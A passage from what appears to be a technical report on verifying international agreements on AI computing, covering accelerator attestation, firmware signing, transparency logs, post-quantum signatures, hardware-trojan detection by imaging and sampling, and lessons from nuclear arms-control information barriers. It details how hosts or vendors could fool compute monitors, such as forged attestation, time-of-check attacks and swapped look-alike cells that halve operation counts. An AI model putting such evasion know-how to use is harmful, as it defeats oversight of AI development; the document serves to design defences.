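The certificates are harder to replace than the manifests. Whoever controls Nvidia's root key could certify a key held on an ordinary computer, and a program there could sign a report that passes verification for a GPU running different firmware. Rebuilding the firmware wouldn't expose the forgery, because the forger would also know the approved digest and could put it in the report.

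Nvidia could also make genuine chips fail verification. Its *API Documentation* describes a service that gives the current status of each device's identity certificate. If the US government ordered Nvidia to revoke the certificates of every GPU in a Chinese data centre, any inspector who relied on that service would have to reject the GPUs' logs. The parties can avoid this by recording each chip's public key when the host installs the chip, with the inspector present. The inspector can then check reports against the recorded keys without asking Nvidia.

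The list does not protect against a vendor that kept a copy of the chip's secret. One remedy is to add secrets that the vendor never had. Caliptra already lets an owner burn extra random bits into the fuses after delivery and derives a second identity from them. An agreement could have the host and the inspector each add a value before the chip enters service:

s = H(s_vendor ‖ s_host ‖ s_inspector)

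Here ‖ means joining the values end to end. The vendor and the host couldn't compute s without the inspector's value, even if they worked together. The inspector would have to load that value from its own device, because the host's computer could copy anything that passed through it. The scheme also assumes that the chip has no hidden circuit for reading s back out.

### What runs between two checks

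A digest taken at start-up shows what the chip loaded then, but not what ran before the last restart or whether the code in memory has changed since. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) describes this "time of check, time of use" (TOCTOU) problem for sensors that measure energy use. An attacker could replace a sensor's software with a version that reports false readings, then restore the approved software just before the next check.

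Suppose an inspector attests an accelerator once a day. The host could run the approved logger for an hour around each check and, for the other 23 hours, a version that records only half the work. The log would show 12.5 hours' worth of work out of 24, or about 52%, and every check would pass. Checking at random times is of limited help because the challenge passes through the host's network, and the host can delay it while restoring the approved version.

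De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues propose a small circuit that monitors the program memory and records the time of the last change. The chip includes this record in its signed report, so the inspector learns how long the present code has been in place. In a second version, for devices without a trustworthy clock, the circuit stores the inspector's challenge from the first check after a change. If today's report contains last Monday's challenge, the code has not changed since that check.

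They built both versions for a simple microcontroller with a few kilobytes of memory, and formally verified the circuits. An accelerator is far more complex, but a logger on its own small core would be fairly similar to their device. Like that device, the core would need to be restricted to running instructions from program memory. Otherwise an attacker could put code in the data memory and run it from there without affecting the record.

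The logger can also tie its signing key to its code. Under the DICE standard, a chip derives keys from its secret and the digest of the firmware it is about to run. If f is the logger's binary and KDF is a function that turns secrets into keys, then

k = KDF(s, H(f))

A firmware version that halved the count would have a different digest, and so a different key. Its log entries would fail the inspector's signature check even if the inspector rarely asked for an attestation. After a legitimate update, the inspector would request one new attestation to learn the new key.

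Neither remedy detects an attack that changes the logger's data but not its code. For example, an attacker could use a memory error to overwrite the count just before the logger signs it, and the digest and key would still be correct. Only a proof that the code has no such errors, together with memory that the rest of the chip can't write to, would rule this out.

### Who can approve an update

Secure Boot accepts any firmware that carries the vendor's signature, so whoever holds the signing key can replace code that governments have spent months auditing. An inspector would see a new digest at the next attestation and could reject the log, but by then the new code may already have leaked the host's secrets or shut down its accelerators.

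The chip could instead require signatures from several parties. For example, the ROM could hold public keys for the vendor, the United States, China, Brazil and India, and accept an update that any three of them have signed. A thief who steals two keys can't install anything, and if two parties lose their keys, the other three can still update the chip.

An update is blocked if three key holders don't sign it. Suppose someone finds a flaw that lets hosts wind back the logger's index. The vendor and the United States sign the fix the same day, and it needs one more signature. China wants two weeks to examine the change, Brazil's key holder can't be reached, and India is holding out for a concession in another dispute. None of the three objects to the code, but hosts can keep forging entries while the fix waits.

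In general, if a chip needs m signatures out of n, then n − m + 1 parties can block an update:

| Signatures required | Parties needed to install a bad update | Parties needed to block a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

China might well object to the 3-of-5 rule, because an American vendor and the American government would already hold two of the three signatures needed. It could ask that every update carry both governments' signatures. But then either government could block any fix alone, perhaps because its intelligence agency was using the flaw. No threshold avoids this conflict, but the agreement can make blocking less attractive. For instance, a government that withholds its signature from a fix could lose the right to reject log entries because of the flaw the fix would have repaired.

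*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar safeguard for verification tools that can also enforce rules. Several parties would have to approve any enforcement action, which would address a host's fear that one foreign government could switch off its data centre. The paper also lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. A vendor that burned a sixth key into the fuses, or left a debugging port open, could bypass the vote. The attestation report should therefore include a digest of the list of accepted keys, so that both parties can at least see whether the list differs from the agreed one.

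### Public logs of every release

Multi-party approval controls what firmware a chip accepts, and a public log shows everyone what the parties have approved. Before releasing firmware, the vendor adds its digest to the log, which nobody can alter unnoticed. Either the chip refuses firmware that comes without proof of being in the log, or the inspector rejects any attestation with an unlogged digest.

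The list is usually a Merkle tree. Its operator hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single digest, the root, remains. Changing any release would change the root. To prove that one release is among 1,024, the operator needs to supply only the ten digests used to recompute the root, a 320-byte proof that even a small chip could check.

Apple uses such a log in a large commercial service, Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024. The service runs AI models on Apple's servers for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple puts the digest of every production release in an append-only log, and a phone sends its data only to servers that attest to running a listed release. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of listing it, so that researchers could examine it.

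The log makes it hard for Apple to send one user's requests to a special version of the software without leaving public evidence. It offers less protection against a trigger hidden in the version everyone uses, particularly because Apple has published source code for only some components. Apple also designs the chips, certifies their keys and runs the service. An agreement between governments would need to separate these roles and require source code before a release, rather than a software image up to 90 days afterwards, as Apple provides.

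Google keeps a public log of the factory software images for its Pixel phones, and owners can check whether the image on their phone appears in it. This is closer to a firmware log for accelerators, but the check is voluntary.

A log's operator can cheat by keeping two versions. It might show China a list without the special release and show the favoured host's chips a list that includes it. Each list would be internally consistent, so neither party would notice the problem alone. The usual defence is for independent witnesses to sign each new root after checking that the new list extends the last one they saw. The Armored Witness, an open-source device from a team at Google, does this, and its own firmware must appear in a public log before it will run. Each government could operate a witness, and chips could require several witnesses' signatures on a root.

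### Old versions and waiting periods

The signatures on an approved release stay valid even after someone finds a flaw in it. A host could therefore reinstall an old version of the logger and exploit a flaw that the vendor has since fixed. To prevent this, many chips store a minimum version number in one-way fuses and reject older versions.

Someone could also use the fuses against the host. Whoever can raise the minimum version can permanently disable the version that the host's engineers audited, leaving the host to choose between a new version and no accelerator. Raising the minimum should therefore need the same approvals as an update, and should happen only after the new version has run without trouble for some weeks. An inspector can instead set its verifier to reject reports from versions below a chosen minimum, and can undo that setting if it turns out to be a mistake.

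A waiting period gives the parties time to rebuild a release, scan it and check its proof before any chip accepts it. Two weeks might be enough for a small logger, since the automated work takes only hours and governments would spend most of the time on questions to each other. A chip without a reliable clock can't enforce the wait itself, but the key holders can, by withholding their signatures until the period ends.

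The wait is dangerous when the release repairs a flaw that attackers already know about. The agreement could allow an urgent fix immediately if four of the five parties approve it, or after the full two weeks if only three do. But if the chip's ROM accepts any three signatures, the hardware won't stop three key holders from ignoring the wait, although the public log would show that they did.

### Signature algorithms that every party can accept

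All of these measures fail if someone can forge signatures. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are US government standards for cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought the migration of their own systems forward to the first half of 2027.

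They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. A Chinese inspector therefore has to assume that the US government knows which widely used algorithms are weak, and that China may not. This threatens the 3-of-5 rule if all five parties sign with the same algorithm, because a party that learns to break it can forge the other signatures and install any firmware it likes.

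A chip maker can't easily change the firmware-checking algorithm later. The US National Security Agency's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) warns that this algorithm is often fixed for the life of a system. In an advisory on 2 December 2026, the agency told owners of national security systems to identify equipment they cannot patch, and stressed that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). It also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). An accelerator with its signature check in ROM could easily become such equipment.

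The NSA prefers two schemes for signing firmware, LMS and XMSS, whose security rests on a cryptographic hash function. They also suit the logger, because the log, the reference values and the Merkle tree already depend on a hash function, so the signatures need not add another mathematical assumption. Each LMS or XMSS key can sign only a limited number of times, but a logger should need few updates. The signer must never use the same one-time part of a key twice, because that could allow forgeries. To prevent this, each government would need a reliable signing device and careful rules for backups.

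Log entries are harder because the chip has to sign so many. An LMS key that can produce 32,768 signatures would last 3.7 years at one entry an hour. The logger's index already prevents it from signing two different entries with the same number, so the index could also track which one-time keys the logger has used.

The main alternative is ML-DSA, a NIST standard without this limit. At its highest security level, a signature is 4,627 bytes, about 53 times the size of the 88-byte entry. A year of hourly entries would still take up only about 41 megabytes per chip.

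ML-DSA relies on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Confidence in them fell slightly in late 2026. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers, examined a new quantum algorithm for attacking them. The group found that the attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, and that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. But the attack exploits the same kind of structure that ML-DSA uses, and the group expects others to improve it. These results are separate from the weaknesses in the joint statement.

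Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) advised organisations already using ML-DSA to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes. That makes sense for software that can be updated next year, but ROM designers have to plan further ahead. Newer schemes can also fail quickly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme.

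CIRG encourages designers to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. A chip could require two signatures from each approving party, one hash-based and one from ML-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both. Log entries could also carry both kinds of signature. Governments that distrust one another's standards could choose different algorithms. China has some reason to distrust American standards, because in 2014 NIST withdrew a random-number generator after evidence that the NSA, which had promoted it, could have built a backdoor into it. Each added algorithm means more code in the ROM to review and prove correct.

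The post-quantum standards also make it harder to prevent leaks through the signature, because that calls for a scheme with exactly one valid signature per entry. Some older RSA-based schemes have this property, but a large quantum computer could break them. ML-DSA, LMS and XMSS all allow many valid signatures for the same message. ML-DSA has a mode that uses no fresh randomness, but nobody can tell from a signature whether the chip used it. The host would have to rely on a proof that the logger's code always computes the signature in one fixed way, and on the attestation that the chip is running that code.

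## Checking the silicon against its published design

The chip could still miscount even if governments had read the logger's RTL, rebuilt its firmware and found the right digest in every attestation. A hidden circuit could supply the approved digest whatever code was running. Caliptra's RTL is public, but it shows only what a chip maker was supposed to build. Testing the inspector's fourth claim, that the silicon runs the binary faithfully and counts correctly, requires examining the chips.

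### From RTL to a packaged chip

Several companies usually handle a design before it becomes a chip:

1. The vendor's design software translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of standard cells and the connections between them. A standard cell is a ready-made group of transistors that does one small job, such as inverting a signal. The foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip, supplies a library of these cells.
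2. More software places the cells and routes the wires. This produces the layout, a file with the exact shapes on every layer of the chip.
3. A mask maker turns the layout into masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer.
4. The foundry prints the layers onto silicon wafers.
5. A packaging company cuts up the wafers, tests the chips and mounts them with their memory. The vendor or a contractor sets the fuses.

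A change could enter at any step of design or manufacturing. A vendor's employee or a corrupted design program could add a circuit to the netlist, and a block bought from another company could already contain one. Someone could replace a mask or put an extra chip in the package. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) considers one person who gets access to the layout file and swaps a few cells. The normal production process would then carry the change into the finished chips without anyone else's help.

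Governments can't easily check a layout by rebuilding it, as they would with firmware. Baker and colleagues note that design software may produce a different layout each time it runs, and that a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Laying out a logger would take much less computing, but the vendor would still have to keep every setting and source of randomness constant in complicated commercial software.

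### Faithful copies of a dishonest design

Inspectors have to check whether the chip matches its design and, separately, whether the design has backdoors. If the RTL makes the counter skip operations, a chip that matches it exactly will still report false numbers. Most research on altered chips assumes an honest designer and a suspect foundry. That assumption fits a defence company that sends its own design abroad, but a Chinese inspector would suspect Nvidia as well as the foundry.

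Reviews and proofs of the RTL can show whether the design is trustworthy, and microscopes can show whether the chip matches its layout. Someone also has to show that the layout matches the RTL, for example by working out the circuit from the shapes in the layout and comparing it with the RTL. Companies already extract circuits from chips to investigate failures and patent disputes, but Baker and colleagues list a reliable check of a scanned layout against the RTL as an open research problem.

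The comparison has to cover more than the logger. Baker and colleagues warn that a published root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to anything important. They also suggest scanning the memory that holds the first firmware to run, since malicious code there could report a false digest of itself. For a logger, that would mean reading the ROM's contents from the silicon and comparing them with the governments' own build.

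### Photographing every cell

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well imaging can find altered cells. One team changed ten cells in the layout file of each of four real chips, and a second team had to find where the files no longer matched the chips. The second team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, where the cells are, and photographed that layer with a scanning electron microscope (SEM). Software then compared the cells with the layout.

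The second team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It found every change in the chips made with 90, 65 and 40 nm processes, but only seven of the ten in the 28 nm chip. Smaller numbers mean newer processes with finer features, and current accelerators use processes marketed as 5 nm or smaller. The software also raised 517 false alarms, 360 of them on the 28 nm chip, and someone would have to check each one.

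Photographing each chip took 23 to 53 hours, although the areas were only about 1 to 2 mm². At the 28 nm chip's rate of 37 hours per square millimetre, one microscope would need almost three and a half years for an 800 mm² accelerator. Newer chips would take longer because their features are smaller.

Photographing only the logger and its root of trust is more realistic. Advanced chips can hold more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. At that density, the 6.6 million transistors in Caliptra's logic would occupy less than 0.07 mm², which would take about two and a half hours to image at the 28 nm rate. If the features were four times smaller, each picture would need 16 times as many pixels, and imaging would take about 40 hours.

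That estimate covers one layer. An attacker could leave the cells alone and reroute a wire above them, so inspectors would also need pictures of the metal layers, of which an advanced chip has dozens. Baker and colleagues suggest grinding each of several chips down to a different layer, so that many microscopes can work at once. This is faster but destroys more chips.

### Cells that look the same

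Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the 2023 images to find out whether a better microscope would have caught the changes at 28 nm. They averaged up to 50 images of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. The 28 nm library contained five pairs of cells that had different functions but identical via positions. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each, and the 65 nm library had none, though some of its pairs were very similar.

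The cells in most of these pairs do opposite jobs. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter flips it. The researchers used such pairs to put a backdoor into a layout of Ibex, the open processor whose design lowRISC has proved correct. Swapping two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat all code as having the highest privilege. They did not manufacture the altered chip, but they had pictures of nearly all the cells it would contain. The proof would still hold for the original Ibex design but would not apply to the altered chip.

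A similar swap could falsify a count. Suppose a counter adds 2 for every combined multiplication and addition, and the designers set that 2 (binary 10) with two "tie" cells, one supplying a constant 1 and the other a constant 0. If someone swaps the cells, the counter adds 1 (binary 01) instead, and an accelerator that has done 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations reports 1.8 × 10¹⁸. In the 40 nm library, the two kinds of tie cell look identical from the back of the chip.

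Designers can prevent this by not using the cells that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues banned nine types of cell from the 28 nm design, its area grew by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still use a banned cell, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. The researchers' improved software also found all the changes planted in the 2023 test, including the three that the original team missed.

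They studied only four libraries, none newer than 28 nm, and expect the problem to be worse in newer ones. They also left out attacks that change the chemical treatment of the silicon without changing any shapes. Special electron microscopy can reveal some of these changes, but imaging a whole chip this way would be expensive. A vendor that wants its logger to be inspectable should test the foundry's library for look-alike cells before finishing the layout.

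### X-rays

X-rays pass through a chip, so they could in principle show every layer without destroying the chip. The sharpest pictures come from ptychography, in which a computer combines many overlapping X-ray patterns into one image. In 2024 a team led by the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of 4 nm on a modern commercial chip. But the team destroyed the chip by cutting out a piece less than 5 micrometres across, and used X-rays from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator.

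A related method, laminography, works on flat samples. The institute has used it to image a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm, but scanning is slow. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (Kang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a somewhat coarser scan of about 0.001 mm² took 11.1 hours. At that rate, a full square millimetre would take about 15 months.

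Kang and colleagues cut the scanning time to 42 minutes by taking a sixteenth as many views and having a neural network fill in the rest. A square millimetre would then take about a month to scan and require a lot of computing. But the network fills gaps with structures that are plausible for a chip, and an inspector is looking for something that shouldn't be there. Inspectors should test this method on chips with known alterations before relying on it.

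Few governments would want to depend on a rival's synchrotron, so laboratory machines matter too. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at NIST, the American standards agency, around a modified electron microscope. It scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nm. The team's previous detector needed about 240 hours for the same region. At the new speed, one square millimetre of the same thin circuit would still take more than three years, or about eight months at the faster speed the team thinks possible. The team also had to thin the chip to a few micrometres on each side of the transistors, so it didn't survive as a working product.

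### Infrared light through the back

The hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang introduced a much cheaper method in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023). Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nm, so a slightly modified digital camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back. The chip can stay on its circuit board and keeps working afterwards. Becker's MIT undergraduate thesis, *Open-IRIS*, describes a low-cost, open-source version that any government could build for itself.

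A microscope in air can't separate details much closer together than half the wavelength of the light, or about 525 nm here, which is too coarse to show individual transistors. Huang therefore combines the pictures with electrical self-tests, which check that the small circuits behave correctly. An attacker would need extra circuitry to fake the results, and the pictures can show that the chip has no unexplained block of circuits large enough to do it.

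Huang's blog post *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (May 2026) gives a more precise result about hidden memory on the Baochip-1x, a mostly open-source 22 nm chip that he helped design. A dishonest designer could add a few kilobytes of memory to such a chip without noticeably changing its size or power use. The memory could stay switched off until it received a secret sequence of numbers, so software that searched every address would not find it. An attacker could use it to hide malicious code from the start-up checks.

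Infrared pictures show each block of memory, but not single bits. Inspectors can count the blocks and compare the number with the RTL. They can also measure a block's width, because the circuits that read and write its columns are wide enough to see. In one memory that stores 1,024 words of 32 bits, Huang could count 16 of these circuits on each side of the block. Anyone who widened the memory would have to add more of them.

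Extra rows are harder to spot because individual rows are too small to see. However, a memory with 1,024 words already uses every address its decoder can handle, so adding even four more words would require another level of decoding and visibly change the block.

That argument applies to someone who has to use the foundry's standard memory designs. A foundry insider who could draw a custom memory might squeeze in an extra row. Huang puts the chance of seeing it at about even, although he thinks an infrared scan would probably reveal it at 22 nm. He concludes that inspection reduces the memory an attacker could hide from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes at most. Inspectors could use an SEM to examine anything suspicious.

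A few dozen bytes would hold very little code, but they could hold a copy of a 32-byte signing key. The attacker would also need space for the circuits that used it. Infrared inspection is therefore good evidence against a hidden program but weak evidence against a miswired counter, because swapping two tie cells needs no extra memory or space.

The method would also be harder to use on an accelerator than on the Baochip-1x. Accelerators have much finer features and far more legitimate memory to account for, and inspectors would have to remove the cooler from the back of the chip. The method would suit a small recorder built with an older process and placed outside the accelerator.

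### Electrical tests

Inspectors can test every chip electrically without damaging it. The simplest test for a logger is to run a calculation with a known number of operations and read the counter. This would expose the swapped tie cells immediately, because they halve every count.

An attacker could get past such tests by adding a secret trigger. But Dorschel and colleagues note that a trigger needs many more altered cells than a permanent fault, which makes it easier to spot under a microscope. Imaging and electrical tests therefore work best together.

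Inspectors can also measure a chip's power use, radio emissions or timing and compare the results with those from a "golden" chip, one known to be unaltered. But a few added cells may change the readings by less than the normal variation between chips. A golden chip is also hard to get when nobody trusts the manufacturer. Inspectors could take these measurements on one chip, then grind it down and photograph it. If the pictures matched the design, the inspectors could use that chip's measurements as the standard for others.

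Designers can build in circuits that detect tampering, for example by changing speed if someone alters the chip around them, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out that a dishonest foundry could alter those circuits too. Designers can also fill the empty space in a layout to leave no room for additions, but this protection is also incomplete. In a contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers tried to protect layouts for a 7 nm process against three attackers, and even highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

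| Method | Finest detail | Time | Main expense | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing layers and using an SEM | A few nanometres | 23 to 53 hours for one layer of 1 to 2 mm² | Microscopes, skilled staff and the chips | No |
| X-rays from a synchrotron | 4 nm on a cut-out piece, about 19 nm on a flat sample | 11 hours for 0.001 mm², or 42 minutes with a neural network | Time at a particle accelerator | Not if someone cuts out a piece |
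| X-rays in a laboratory | 75 to 80 nm | Just over 10 hours for about 0.0004 mm² | A modified electron microscope and a special detector | No, because of the thinning |
| Infrared through the back | About 500 nm | Short enough to check chips individually | A modified camera and a light source | Yes |
| Electrical tests | No picture | Depends on the number of tests | Test equipment, and a golden chip for comparisons | Yes |

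### How many chips to destroy

Inspectors can use destructive imaging only on a sample. Suppose someone has altered a fraction f of the chips. A randomly chosen chip is clean with probability 1 − f, so n chips are all clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of catching at least one altered chip is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the inspectors need to sample n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) accelerators, rounded up. The table also gives the cost of the sampled accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each, and the time one microscope would need at 40 hours per chip, which is enough to image one layer of the logger.

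| Share of chips altered | Samples for 95% confidence | Cost of the chips | Time on one microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million | 7 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million | 16 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million | Almost 14 years |

The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random, so neither the vendor nor the host must be able to influence or predict the choice. Where inspectors sample matters just as much. If a vendor sells a million accelerators and sends 1,000 altered ones to a favoured host, inspectors sampling worldwide need 2,995 chips, but they need only one if they sample in that host's data centre and every chip there is altered.

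The formula also assumes that inspection always detects an altered chip. If it does so with probability q, f becomes qf. With q at 70%, the required number of samples rises from 299 to 427. If the attacker used only cells that look identical, q is zero and no number of samples will reveal the change.

Finally, the chips must not be swapped after the inspection. A host could pass with chips that match the published design, then install altered ones as replacements for failed hardware. The inspector would need a record of every chip's key, a way to detect tampering, and samples from each new delivery.

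An inspector would have a good chance of catching a host that hides a tenth of its computing by sampling a small number of chips. If the altered chips halved their counts, the host would need to have a fifth of its chips altered, and 14 samples would give a 95% chance of catching one. If the altered chips reported nothing, the host would need a tenth of its chips altered, and 29 samples would give the same chance.

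One altered chip may be enough to leak data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the example of a single altered part inside a group of AI chips that share unencrypted data. If one chip in 100,000 is altered, the host would have to destroy 95,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Limiting what the logger can read and send protects the host better.

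### Untrusted designers, foundries and keys

The Oxford researchers doubt that anyone can verify a leading chip after manufacture. They know of no way to image its tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. They see more hope in governments watching the design and manufacture together, but expect companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, to resist because it could expose their trade secrets. Older and simpler chips are easier to inspect, but slower.

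Baker and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They think inspectors could deal with an untrusted designer and foundry by getting the design disclosed, searching it for flaws, and then either taking apart a random sample of chips or overseeing production. They also warn that a designer might understate a chip's performance. An inspector who used the stated maximum to check the log would set the limit too low, so they suggest working out the true figure from the circuits.

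The two reports disagree less if the inspection covers only a logger. Inspectors could feasibly photograph 0.07 mm² of silicon on 29 chips, but not whole accelerators. However, they would also have to trace the wires from the logger to the counters, which are spread across the chip, and confirm that nothing else can write to the logger's memory.

Both reports treat key generation as an unsolved problem. Baker and colleagues worry that an untrusted designer or manufacturer could interfere when the chip's private key is created, or misuse its authority to sign firmware. They recommend a way to revoke stolen keys. Harack and colleagues note serious open questions about the security of keys stored on chips, including those in new Nvidia GPUs. They suggest that both sides monitor the supply chain and that inspectors attend the installation. Examining the chip under a microscope can't help much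 here, because copying a key doesn't change how the chip looks.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate relies on simpler, purpose-built hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked, not on verifying leading chips. Baker and colleagues give no date for trustworthy features inside AI chips, but they expect other methods to be ready sooner. They also warn that governments may have to replace millions of insecure chips.

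Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise expect most verification methods to need years of research, though they think physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology. All three reports came out before AI made formal proofs much easier to produce in 2026. AI may well shorten the work of comparing a layout with its RTL, but a vendor that changes its logger for easier inspection still has to design, manufacture and install new chips.

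## Inspection devices built and checked by both sides

Accelerators with inspectable loggers are years away, and one party would still distrust the vendor that designed them. The host and the inspector could instead build a separate measuring device together. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried to build such devices since the late 1980s. To confirm that a container holds a warhead, an inspector has to measure its radiation, but detailed measurements would reveal the warhead's design.

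MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, distinguish what each party needs from an inspection device. The host *certifies* the device by making sure that nothing sensitive can get out of it. The inspector *authenticates* it by gaining enough confidence that its results reflect what is in the container. With AI chips, a host worried about leaks needs certification, while an inspector worried about a halved count needs authentication.

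Satisfying either the host or the inspector alone is fairly easy, but they conflict over who handles the device last. The host's engineers could add a switch that forces a good result if they keep the device the night before a measurement, and the inspector could add a transmitter if given the same chance. After the measurement, the host won't let the inspector take the device home for a closer look, because its memory may hold secret readings.

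### Turning a secret measurement into a yes or no

An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that keeps the detailed readings inside the device and shows only an agreed answer, usually as a red or green light. Suppose the parties agree on a threshold of 2 kg of plutonium, and the container holds 4.3 kg. The computer inside the barrier calculates the mass, compares it with 2 kg and turns on the green light. The inspector learns only that the mass is above 2 kg.

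The threshold has to stay fixed. An inspector who could change it before each measurement could halve the range of possible masses every time, and 13 measurements would be enough to find a mass between 0 and 8 kg to the nearest gram.

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, call this the attribute approach. The alternative is to compare an item's radiation pattern with a template, which is the pattern recorded from an item that both parties accept as genuine. This takes minutes instead of hours and works with simpler detectors, but somebody has to store the template, which is secret.

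An AI agreement could use the same idea to check whether a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations, as in the FlexHEG proposals. But the barrier also hides the readings that an inspector would use to check the device. From the outside, the inspector can't tell a working device from one wired to always show a green light.

### The Russian-American system

The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, brought together the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to find ways to verify plutonium from weapons without revealing secrets. In August 2001, American experts demonstrated a measuring system with an information barrier to a Russian delegation, according to *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*. The system was complex, with four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine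 the results.

All three parties also worked on the initial design of another system, the AVNG. The United States paid for it, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it (Smith and MacArthur, *AVNG*, 2019). Its lights showed whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1 (Kondratov et al., *Testing the AVNG*, 2010). A low ratio is typical of weapons plutonium.

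A dishonest builder would want such a device to work properly during tests and cheat on real items. The AVNG's designers made this harder by using two computers (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010, *AVNG Authentication Features*). The control computer had information on whether the item was secret. If it wasn't, the system could show the full readings on an external monitor. If it was, the system showed only the lights. Data could travel from the measurement computer to the control computer but not back, so the measurement computer did the same calculations either way.

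This is a good design for a logger too, because code can't be written to cheat only during normal use if it has no way to distinguish normal use from a test. But the measurement computer might have been able to identify a test sample by its radiation, and inspectors would still have had to examine the control computer, which did have information about which samples were tests.

VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG to American observers over three days in June 2009. The equipment was in a secure area, so the observers sat in a conference room, connected by telephone. Each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's measurements. To check that each video was new, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera.

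The observers chose which plutonium sample the Russians measured next, and once asked for a calibration with an empty container. The results were consistent with their choices. The observers already knew the design well from years of joint meetings, and Thron and colleagues report that all this increased the observers' confidence. But the waving and the baggage tags were evidence only about the video, not about whether the electronics contained a hidden switch.

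### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them, so the British team couldn't share any weapons information. The first device was therefore built to detect cobalt-60, a stand-in that revealed no secrets, so the two teams could discuss everything freely, according to the UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*. In 2009 they built two prototypes from one agreed design, one in each country (United Kingdom–Norway Initiative presentation, 2012).

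A later version measured plutonium. The teams tested it in 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland, improved its analysis, and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). It ran on a modern 8-bit microcontroller, and the teams published the software and circuit diagrams.

They wrote the software in both Ada and assembly language to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is a programming language that people can read fairly easily, but it needs a compiler, which an attacker could have corrupted. Assembly language corresponds closely to the machine's own instructions but is much harder to follow.

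By 2015 the device could confirm the presence of weapons-grade plutonium under laboratory conditions. Norway and the United Kingdom still described it as a research tool and warned that it would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

An exercise in December 2010 had shown one reason why. Norwegians played inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site, and the British hosts refused to explain how the weapon containers were built. So the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work, and began to wonder whether the host could fake a measurement. Data centre inspectors would have the same trouble if they understood every part of a recorder but the host wouldn't show them the cables around it.

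### Why Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe

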